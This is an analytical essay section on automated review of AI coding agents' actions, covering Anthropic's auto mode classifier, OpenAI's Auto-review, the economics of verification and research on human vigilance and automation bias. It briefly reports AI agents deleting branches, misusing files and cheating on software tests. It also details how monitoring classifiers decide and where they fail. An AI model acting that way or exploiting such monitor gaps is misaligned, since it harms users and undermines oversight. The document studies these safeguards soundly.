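Supporters of automatic checks argue that people gain control when software settles the routine requests, because they have time to understand the rest. In an example OpenAI published about its own coding agent, an automatic reviewer dealt with 717 of 720 requests and left three for the user. A developer with 30 minutes a day for approvals would have 2.5 seconds for each of 720 requests, but ten minutes for each of three. The argument depends on the software correctly choosing which requests to pass on.

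### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic's version, auto mode, began on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and became available to all users on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. It promised to email the administrators of larger organisations before changing their default.

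The launch announcement describes a classifier, a separate AI model that checks each action before it runs and labels it safe or risky. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules written by the user or their organisation, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder, since the user can inspect those edits afterwards. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

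In the version that Anthropic described in March, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the action again and reasons through the decision, which clears many false alarms. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to a bad decision. Schulman's leash, by contrast, relies on the AI to explain its action to the reviewer.

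The classifier has to check whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. It should therefore block the branch deletion in Anthropic's incident log, because the deletion is irreversible and a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own machine. It should also enforce limits that users set in conversation, so if a user tells the agent to wait for their review before releasing the software, the classifier should block any release until the user lifts that condition.

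Safe actions proceed without a prompt. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user, so a mistaken block usually means one more attempt. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the pending action. In sessions with nobody there to answer, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

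### How many users had already left manual approval

Anthropic's best argument for the change is that many users no longer had the protection it replaced. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which is nearly the same permission because a Python script can do almost anything. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

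Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly half of all users had given the agent very broad permission. If they cover only those who had written a rule, about a quarter of all users had. Either figure is large enough to support Anthropic's point.

A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks bypassed. A small group of heavy users could account for many of these sessions, and some of them may have been working in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers bypassing acceptable because the agent cannot damage the rest of the machine. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since one click on a harmless command is enough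 to be counted.

OpenAI has seen similar behaviour among its own staff, who presumably know the risks better than most people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal Codex users let the agent run every command beginning with "python". Another OpenAI article, about automatic code review, argues that people will bypass any safeguard that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome".

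How much auto mode improves safety depends on what a user did before. Even an imperfect classifier is a large improvement for someone who had turned off every check, but Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action. The company's case therefore depends on careful reviewers being rare. Its experiment suggests they are, since paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands while auto mode blocked 89%.

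### OpenAI's automatic review

OpenAI released its own version, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can edit certain files and run commands but cannot reach the network. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox. Auto-review sends those requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the limits of the sandbox stay the same.

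In the example at the start of this section, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about three. Trębacz and colleagues say Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They call the example illustrative, and the proportions change with the task and sandbox settings.

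One reason to use a second agent to review actions is that the main agent's job is to finish the user's task, so it may treat the need for approval as one more obstacle. The second agent only has to decide whether the action should run. A human developer with a deadline is in much the same position as the main agent, because refusing a request delays their own work.

Auto-review approves about 99% of requests, more than the 97% approval rate that Anthropic presents as a sign of reflexive clicking. Neither rate shows how many bad requests got through. The stronger argument for the software is that it checks the seven-hundredth request as carefully as the first, which few people could do.

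OpenAI's Auto-review also interrupts the agent after refusing three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that users have sometimes received too many approval requests because the sandbox was too restrictive.

Under the default settings, even ordinary network requests and simple scripts needed the user's approval. OpenAI advises people who still see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, so that harmless actions don't go to the reviewer.

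### The claimed gain in output

Anthropic says auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't say whether it compared them with other users or with their own earlier work.

If the figure comes from comparing auto mode users with other users, the difference may have existed before they switched. For example, a company's keenest Claude Code users might submit ten pull requests a week while everyone else submits eight. If only the keen users switch to auto mode, they will still submit 25% more than their colleagues even if it has no effect on their work. When Anthropic published the figure, customers on these plans had to opt in to auto mode, and the people most likely to do so are those who already give agents a lot of work.

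Comparing the same people before and after would remove that problem, but models and working methods also changed during 2026, which would confound the comparison. Anthropic could have isolated the effect of auto mode by making it the default for a random half of accounts and comparing the two halves.

The claim is still plausible. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can work through the night. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck (2026) that he started one at 10 p.m., and that it ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Anthropic published Vorwerck's article, *Running auto mode in production*.

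A person still had to review those pull requests. If a team produces 25% more pull requests and spends the same total time reviewing, each one gets 20% less time on average. Auto mode removes the wait before each command, but the team may still be limited by human review when someone has to approve the finished code.

### The vendor's interest

Anthropic sells the agent, built the classifier and designed the comparison between them and human reviewers. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and presents this as a benefit to customers. Anthropic also benefits, because customers who pay by usage pay more when they let agents run for longer.

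This interest may have influenced the comparison, though it doesn't make the figures false. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". It could also have tested auto mode against people who received fewer prompts, or prompts that explained what a command would do. A classifier can be safer than a tired person answering their eightieth prompt and still be less safe than a well-designed human review.

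Vorwerck's evidence from the software company Gusto has a similar weakness. Auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, but this figure doesn't show whether the refused actions were dangerous. A classifier that blocked harmless commands at random could produce the same number. The article nonetheless takes the figure as proof that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow people down.

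In Anthropic's favour, it stopped charging for the classifier on the plans where auto mode became the default, hired outside testers, and disclosed that the classifier lets some dangerous actions through. It would also lose customers if its agent kept destroying their work. On his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that automatic checks are better than constant prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. That seems the right response to a vendor's tests of its own product.

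### Authority and responsibility

A classifier cannot give permission itself, so it has to infer what the user would permit, and its mistakes often come from this inference. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had allowed, it found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

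The software can also block an action that the user wants to allow. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of an action that Auto-review refused, but the reviewer checks it again and may refuse a second time if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Claude Code has a category of actions, such as sending private code to an outside service, that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. These limits make the system safer, but they shift some of the user's authority to whoever writes the policy.

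None of this makes the software answerable for the result. Corrêa and her co-authors observed that nobody can sue an AI system, and that includes a classifier. Users may have to answer for commands they never saw. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That is reasonable if the user chose auto mode and understood its limits, but less so if the vendor made it the default and the user never considered the alternative. That user would be in the position Elish describes, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

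Supporters can answer that a user who clicked through prompts without reading them was already in that position. Under auto mode, the organisation can at least decide beforehand which actions to forbid and who must approve the rest, and hold the people who wrote those rules accountable.

### Which decisions stay with people

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeated this advice in its report on the new default. The engineer at Gusto already switches out of auto mode and checks each command by hand when he works on live systems, having weighed the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

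Other customers keep people involved when an action affects someone else. Nuro's engineer switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages.

This advice works only if people recognise a high-stakes task before it starts. An agent that begins with a routine bug fix may later propose a change to a live database, and a user who has stopped watching won't know to switch modes. The classifier blocks production releases by default, but only when it recognises them. A written rule is more dependable. Organisations can require Claude Code to ask for approval before specified commands, even in auto mode.

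Without such rules, people mostly see the actions that the classifier has already stopped. They can correct a mistaken block, but they cannot stop a dangerous action that the classifier allowed. So among actions that reach the classifier, the share of dangerous ones caught before they run cannot exceed the share the classifier catches.

Reviewing the results afterwards can catch some of the mistakes that automatic checks miss, provided that someone can still undo the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. The paper proposes holding an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user has reviewed them together, and interrupting the user during the work only when the agent tries to open something sensitive.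 Those interruptions are needed because the user can restore a file deleted in the temporary area, but can't undo the agent having read a password.

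## The case that human checking is the real limit on growth

Catalini and colleagues argue that code adds to the economy only if someone can tell that it does what people wanted. Anthropic presents the extra pull requests from auto mode users as a gain in output, but if agents write 25% more code and reviewers can check only as much as before, nobody yet knows whether the extra code is growth.

The case is strong because bad work can pass for good work until the damage appears. Catalini and colleagues call this "counterfeit utility". Software can pass every test and still contain a weakness that nobody notices until it causes a failure. A fund run by an AI agent can earn steady returns for years by taking on a small risk of an enormous loss. In both cases the company books revenue and the national accounts record growth, but some of that growth disappears when the loss arrives. Buyers who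 can't tell careful work from careless work won't pay extra for care, so careless sellers can undercut careful ones.

### Two costs that move apart

In the model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. In the simplified version, tasks run from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and the cost of automating one is its difficulty divided by the available computing power. A firm automates a task once that cost drops below a person's wage. With the wage set at 1, firms automate the easiest 20% of tasks when computing power is 0.2 and the easiest 80% when it is 0.8.

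The cost to verify follows a different formula:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience.

The feedback delay is the time before an error becomes apparent, which may be milliseconds for a mistake in code and years for a bad investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee a failure without waiting for it. The firm checks a task only if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay to check that task.

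This formula counts the delay, whereas the throughput ceiling depends on the minutes a reviewer spends. An investor may approve a start-up in an afternoon but remain accountable for the decision for ten years, and the model counts all ten years.

Companies can add computing power quickly, but people build experience over a career. Experts can also become too expensive to use. If a reviewer with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

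The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, agents can do 60 cheaply, people can afford to check 50, and 35 are both. The gap is 10 percentage points, but people can't afford to check 25 of the tasks that agents can do cheaply. The paper acknowledges that the danger comes from these unchecked tasks, not from the gap itself.

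The verifiable share of deployment is the share of the agents' work that people can check. In this example, agents can do 60 tasks and people can check 35 of them, so the share is about 58%. If agents could do all 100 tasks and people could still check only 50, the share would fall to 50%, and more computing power would not raise it.

### Four zones of work

The two costs divide work into four zones.

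| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | A short program that the user can run and judge at once |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | A vast body of AI-written code that nobody can afford to read line by line |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | A plumbing repair, where the owner can see whether the leak has stopped |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | An early investment in a start-up that may take ten years to succeed or fail |

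Chatbots and image generators spread early, according to Catalini and colleagues, because users could judge the results in seconds. As AI improves, plumbing repairs could move into the Safe Industrial Zone, which would benefit everyone. Start-up investing could move into the Runaway Risk Zone, because an agent that writes persuasive reports and meets its quarterly targets can seem successful long before anyone knows whether it chose good companies. Tasks can also become riskier without any improvement in AI. If experienced reviewers retire and nobody replaces them, some work that was safe becomes too expensive to check.

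### Why a person in the loop may not last

Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of experienced reviewers to shrink because AI takes over the work that trains them, a problem they call the Missing Junior Loop. A junior engineer who fixes routine bugs learns how software fails. If an agent fixes them instead, the firm saves a salary now but may lack an experienced reviewer in ten years. In the simplified model, people gain experience through hands-on work and practice, and lose it at a steady rate. If AI takes half the hands-on work and nobody adds practice, the stock of experience eventually halves. At a fixed wage, the cost of each check then doubles.

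They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaced workers, while employment held steady or grew where it mostly assisted them. The finding supports the claim that firms are hiring fewer juniors, but it cannot yet show a shortage of expert reviewers, because those workers would have needed years to become experts.

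Simulated practice could replace some of the lost training, as flight simulators do for pilots. But the paper concedes that such practice can bring people only up to the frontier of knowledge, because an agent can also learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly.

Experts also help train their replacements, which the paper calls the Codifier's Curse. When an engineer rejects an agent's code and writes down why, the company can use that record to train the next agent. If one engineer refused to write the explanation, another would do it for the pay.

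The same records can make checking easier, and Catalini and colleagues advise firms to keep logs of rejected work and near misses for that purpose. The Codifier's Curse therefore widens the gap only if these records help agents do the work more than they help people check it.

Firms also have a reason to skip checks they could afford. Suppose a check costs $100 and prevents an expected $300 of harm, but the firm would pay only $30 of that harm itself. The firm gains $70 by skipping the check, while society loses $200. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision, and Catalini and colleagues call the harm from unchecked, misaligned work a "Trojan Horse" externality. They calculate it as the amount of agent work, times the unchecked share, times how far agents have drifted from what people intended.

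Their main remedy is to make firms pay for the harm, through liability or compulsory insurance. If the firm in the example had to pay the full $300, it would buy the check. Insurers also need evidence of how often an agent fails, which gives its maker a reason to collect that evidence. In February 2026, the AI voice company ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent after a certification process that included simulated attacks.

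### The Hollow Economy

If nothing counters these pressures, Catalini and colleagues expect a "Hollow Economy", in which nominal output grows rapidly while people benefit less and lose control over what the economy produces. Agents would write code, trade shares and file automated lawsuits, using real resources to meet targets that no longer match what anyone wants. Past a tipping point, each additional agent would consume more than it contributed. The alternative is an "Augmented Economy", in which better tools, practice and liability rules let checking grow along with the work.

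The paper offers three small-scale precedents. In the 2010 Flash Crash, trading algorithms helped drive buyers out of the American stock market within minutes. In 2021, an algorithm that the property company Zillow used to price houses overvalued them. The same year, Texas's electricity market, which had rewarded low prices more than resilience, failed in extreme weather.

These cases show hidden risk building up while results were good, but they are weak evidence for the rest of the theory. The Texas failure had more to do with market rules than with automation. Zillow bore the losses from its own mistake, whereas the theory mainly concerns firms that pass their losses to others.

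### Using less AI where mistakes cost most

Catalini and colleagues want faster checking so that AI does not have to slow down. In *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Naito argues that in the most dangerous areas people will have to use AI less as it improves. The argument concerns decisions where errors are very harmful and no formal method can prove an answer correct, such as many medical and national security decisions.

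The argument assumes that the law holds people responsible for what AI does, that people can examine only so much in a day, and that competition pushes AI output beyond that amount. Naito calculates expected loss as the number of decisions, times the share with an error that gets past review, times the cost of each error.

Suppose a hospital group makes 10,000 AI-assisted decisions a year, and 0.1% contain a harmful error that nobody catches. At $500,000 each, those ten errors cost $5 million. If the group makes ten times as many decisions and a better model halves the error rate, it has 50 errors costing $25 million. Naito adds that the error rate may not fall that much, because reviewers who read a lot of AI text come to see its style as normal and stop noticing small distortions.

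Naito concludes that organisations should limit AI output to the amount people can examine. The practical measures include daily caps on cases per reviewer, a ban on approving cases in batches, and approval screens designed to slow reviewers down.

The calculation alone doesn't justify a cap, because it leaves out the benefits. If each decision in the example is worth $1,000, the hospital group's net gain rises from $5 million to $75 million even as its total losses grow. An organisation that tried only to minimise losses would make no decisions. Naito also assumes AI output can grow without limit, but a hospital cannot diagnose more patients than it has.

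A better reason for the cap is that the group may not know its true error rate. Naito argues that undetected errors pile up while internal reports look good, until a lawsuit or investigation exposes many at once. When the error rate is unknown and the harm is irreversible, limiting decisions to what people can examine is a reasonable precaution. The cap is harder to defend once an organisation has good evidence that the AI makes fewer serious errors than the people who would otherwise decide. Naito replies that test results may not carry over to unfamiliar cases, and that people would still be liable either way.

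### Cowen's bottlenecks

The economist Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI becomes more productive. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs but the American drug regulator, the FDA, approves the same number of drugs each year, patients get new drugs no faster. This argument doesn't depend on unchecked work being harmful.

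Cowen also draws on the O-Ring model, in which the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team. A basketball team with one poor defender, for example, keeps conceding points to the player that defender guards. Cowen expects people soon to be the weakest performers in areas where AI does well, so much of the AI's extra intelligence will be wasted when it works with them. He estimates that AI will add half a percentage point to annual economic growth, but stresses that this is a guess. Growth of 2.5% instead of 2% would make the economy about 16% larger after 30 years.

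Only some of Cowen's bottlenecks involve checking. Others include energy supplies, workers who dislike AI, and inefficient institutions such as universities, so faster review alone wouldn't remove the limit he describes. He also treats slow drug approval as a fault that the FDA should fix, while Catalini and colleagues treat verification as part of what makes a product worth having. An approval process can include both useful examination and needless waiting, and cutting the waiting would raise output without making drugs less safe.

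The O-Ring argument holds only while people remain on the team. Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations that a machine can do without human collaborators. Firms have a reason to widen that exception, because removing the slowest reviewer removes the bottleneck. It also removes the person who might have caught a mistake. Catalini and colleagues add to Cowen's account a reason to expect harm where the bottleneck disappears.

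### Whether checking must take human time

Catalini and colleagues make the human limit partly true by definition. They reclassify a check as execution once it becomes measurable, as when a programmer turns a requirement into an automatic test. Human verification is then whatever machines cannot yet check. Some of it may always remain, but the definition doesn't establish whether that will be enough to hold back growth.

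They consider using AI to check AI, and accept that its cost would fall towards zero. But they object that two similar AIs will share blind spots, so the checker will approve the errors it would have made itself. This is a real risk, but their model simply assumes a large penalty for it. Suppose agents make 100 serious errors and an independent checker misses 10. A checker with similar blind spots might miss 50, but that is still better than a tired human reviewer who would have missed 70.

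Some evidence suggests that AI checking can work. The paper cites research by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which AI models learned to cheat on software tests, and another model detected the cheating by reading their reasoning. In Anthropic's own comparison, an AI classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. Both results count against a general rule that AI checks are worse than human ones, though neither shows that AI can judge a ten-year investment.

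Checking tools can raise the limit, although Naito argues that they cannot because a person still has to check the tools. After testing a program once for detecting dangerous drug combinations, a hospital can run it on every prescription and retest it only occasionally. Machine-checked mathematical proofs reduce human checking further, since software verifies every step and people need only confirm that the theorem is the one they meant to prove.

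Growth could depend much less on reviewers if machines can take over verification. In a 2025 model by Restrepo, the economy eventually grows in line with computing power because machines have taken over every task essential to growth. Catalini and colleagues dispute the model, and part of the disagreement is over whether verification can be automated.

### Whether unchecked work is worth less

The production equation counts only verified agent work as output, which is a much stronger claim than saying that unchecked work is riskier. If agents always did exactly what people wanted, the Trojan Horse externality would be zero, but the equation would still give their unchecked work no value. But working software is useful to its owner even if nobody has reviewed it.

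Weighing the good results against the bad would be more realistic. Suppose agents make 1,000 unchecked changes to a program, of which 950 are worth $100 each and 50 cause $500 of damage each. The changes are worth $70,000 in total. If each bad change instead causes $5,000 of damage, the total is a loss of $155,000. The changes break even at $1,900 of damage per bad change, so the value of unchecked work depends on how much damage bad changes cause in a given setting.

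Catalini and colleagues can answer that nobody knows these figures without checking. A rare disaster may not appear in them until it happens. A buyer facing unknown risks should pay less, possibly much less where a single failure could be catastrophic, but that doesn't justify valuing every unchecked task at zero.

The equation also fits poorly with the paper's Hollow Economy, in which measured GDP explodes as agents carry out huge numbers of pointless transactions. Unchecked transactions add nothing to output in the equation, so the model would need a separate measure of GDP that counted them to produce this boom.

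### What the data can support

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate any part of the model from data. The curves in their figures use illustrative values they chose, so they cannot show how large the verifiable share is today or how fast it is changing. Naito doesn't estimate anything either.

The paper supports its argument with Google's DORA reports on software development, which associate greater use of AI with less stable releases, even though developers feel more productive. Weak review could explain this, but so could larger code changes or teams still learning to use new tools.

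A proper test would follow similar firms over time and record how much of their agents' work people checked, how long the checks took, and what the checked and unchecked work turned out to be worth. Software companies are the most promising place to run one, because they already keep records of each proposed change, its review and many later failures.

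## Whether reviewers keep looking when approvals are many

Schulman's leash protects people only if they think about the fortieth request as carefully as the first. Green doubts that reviewers can do this reliably, and Anthropic argues that users click by reflex because they see so many prompts. Psychologists have studied attention in similar jobs since the Second World War, and their experiments show several ways a reviewer can miss a bad request. Sending fewer requests would help with only some of them.

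### Long watches, reliable machines and rare targets

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. Though well trained and motivated, they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his 1948 clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring by tank crews and similar teams.

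Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many experiments, people could still tell a signal from a non-signal late in the session but wanted stronger evidence before reporting one, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. The decline is therefore not always a loss of alertness. A developer may likewise understand a command as well at five o'clock as at nine but be less willing to stop work over it. In some experiments with many complex displays, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though people missed signals throughout.

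The signal in the clock test also disappears at once, so a moment's lapse is enough to miss it, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for radiologists, who can study an image until they choose to move on. Mackworth's result therefore applies better to someone watching an agent work than to someone answering its requests.

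Developers usually have their own work to do as well, which affects how closely they review. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when that system failed. For some of them the system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

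When people had nothing to do but monitor, they noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Busy people probably shift their attention from whatever seems predictable to the rest of their work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an AI agent is in this position, trying to get something done while overseeing the agent. The experiment suggests that a colleague whose only job was to review the requests would catch more than a developer in the middle of a release. But the participants monitored gauges for half an hour, which is simpler than judging shell commands.

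People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that people who keep correctly answering "no tool" begin to end each search sooner, sometimes before they have reached the tool.

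Eye-tracking studies of radiologists fit this explanation. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that in more than a third of the cancers radiologists miss, they never looked directly at the area around the cancer. The effect may also grow as targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game that simulates airport screening spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Dangerous commands are probably rare enough in most developers' work for this to matter.

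### Seeing the mistake a moment too late

Some people who miss a rare target have seen it. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the tool search with 20 young adults, who each judged 1,400 pictures in about 80 minutes. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did. Those with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences between these three rates were not statistically significant. Many misses therefore happened because people had got used to pressing "no tool", pressed it again, and realised the mistake too late.

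This finding is less reassuring for approvals. A developer who approves a command and recognises the danger a second later is usually too late, because the agent has already run it. That developer is in the same position as the participants without the key.

The experiment was also small, with ten people in each group, and participants took under three seconds to answer on average. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and they cite a study that found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy. But according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, later experiments have shown that trained radiologists and American airport screeners do miss more targets when targets are rare, and most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

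Psychologists still disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed the misses more to drifting attention than to shortened searches or hasty answers.

### Deferring to the machine

A reviewer can also look carefully and still defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. With approval requests, the reviewer always sees the proposed action first.

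Agreement rates from real offices are consistent with automation bias but can't prove it. Officials in Catalonia use an algorithm called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, and they can confirm or modify its estimate. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, but this rate doesn't show how often they confirmed a mistake.

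An experiment can measure whether reviewers keep looking, because the researchers know the right answers. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, recruited 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich. Participants predicted American school pupils' percentile scores in a national maths test from nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family economic status.

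Each participant judged 20 profiles with the help of a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose recommendations that were almost identical across the two sources, and told participants that both sources were typically wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically counted as their answer. The other 184 saw it already filled in and could change it. Each participant could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for the accuracy of one randomly chosen prediction, but received no feedback during the task.

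These reviewers changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping, but their changes made the answers slightly worse on average. The final predictions were wrong by 18.0 percentiles where people could intervene and by 17.4 where they couldn't. Reviewers were also less likely to adjust large errors, which Sele and Chugunova defined as recommendations that missed the true score by at least 26 percentiles. They adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they did adjust, they moved the large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the smaller ones by 11.3.

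Automation bias explains only part of this. Participants were equally likely to change recommendations from the model and from a person, but they made smaller changes to the model's. They corrected large errors less, regardless of the source.

A better explanation is that the participants had no way to recognise a large error. A model that uses nine facts about a pupil will go badly wrong when the pupil is unusual for someone with those nine facts. The participants saw the same nine facts, so closer attention would not have told them which pupils were unusual. The gap of four percentage points shows that this kind of reviewer doesn't find large errors, but it is too small to show that people avoid them.

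This limits how far the experiment applies to coding agents. A developer who approves "python3 setup.py" without opening the script is much like the students, but opening it would provide the evidence the students lacked. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might do better, though they also cite research suggesting that experts might rely on the recommendations less and so become less accurate.

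### Losing the skill to check

A tired reviewer may recover overnight, but lost skill takes longer to restore. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) made this argument about factories and power plants. She observed that designers automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one, yet must take over when something unusual is wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had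 learned by running them by hand, and that the next generation would not have had that training. Catalini and colleagues make the same prediction about junior engineers.

Passing problems to a supervisor doesn't avoid the difficulty, since supervisors lose their skills in the same way. Asking for proof of attention doesn't avoid it either. Some managers made operators keep a log of the readings, but Bainbridge remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She also saw a deeper problem in asking an operator to check a computer installed because it made better decisions. The operator can judge whether the results look acceptable, but can't confirm each decision as the computer makes it.

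Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents. They cite research in which developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they were supposed to review and had trouble fixing even simple problems. Experienced developers also relied too much on an agent when working in a programming language they didn't know well. Some of this evidence comes from developers' own accounts, so nobody can yet say how much skill people lose over years of supervising agents.

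If Bainbridge is right, automatic checks have a drawback. A classifier that settles nearly every request saves the user's attention, but it also takes away practice in judging commands and leaves the user only the few hard cases. Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, and she concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

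### Anthropic's test of paid testers

None of these experiments involved an AI agent asking for permission. In August 2026, Anthropic published one that did. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

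Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six commands that auto mode would have allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table shows that adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the total number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

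The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Anthropic presents this as evidence that approving many prompts wears people down.

But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the beginning. If they had all kept up their early catch rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands and still missed about 874. Tiredness can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between people and the classifier, and the testers must have had other reasons to approve dangerous commands. They may not have recognised the danger, may not have read the prompt even when fresh, or may have thought it didn't matter.

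The fall from 17% to 5% also has more than one possible cause. A person who sees fifty harmless prompts learns to expect harmless prompts, which is the rarity effect that Wolfe and colleagues found. The person also learns that the agent is predictable, and predictability made the people in the flight simulator complacent. A break might relieve tiredness, but it would not change what the testers had learned to expect.

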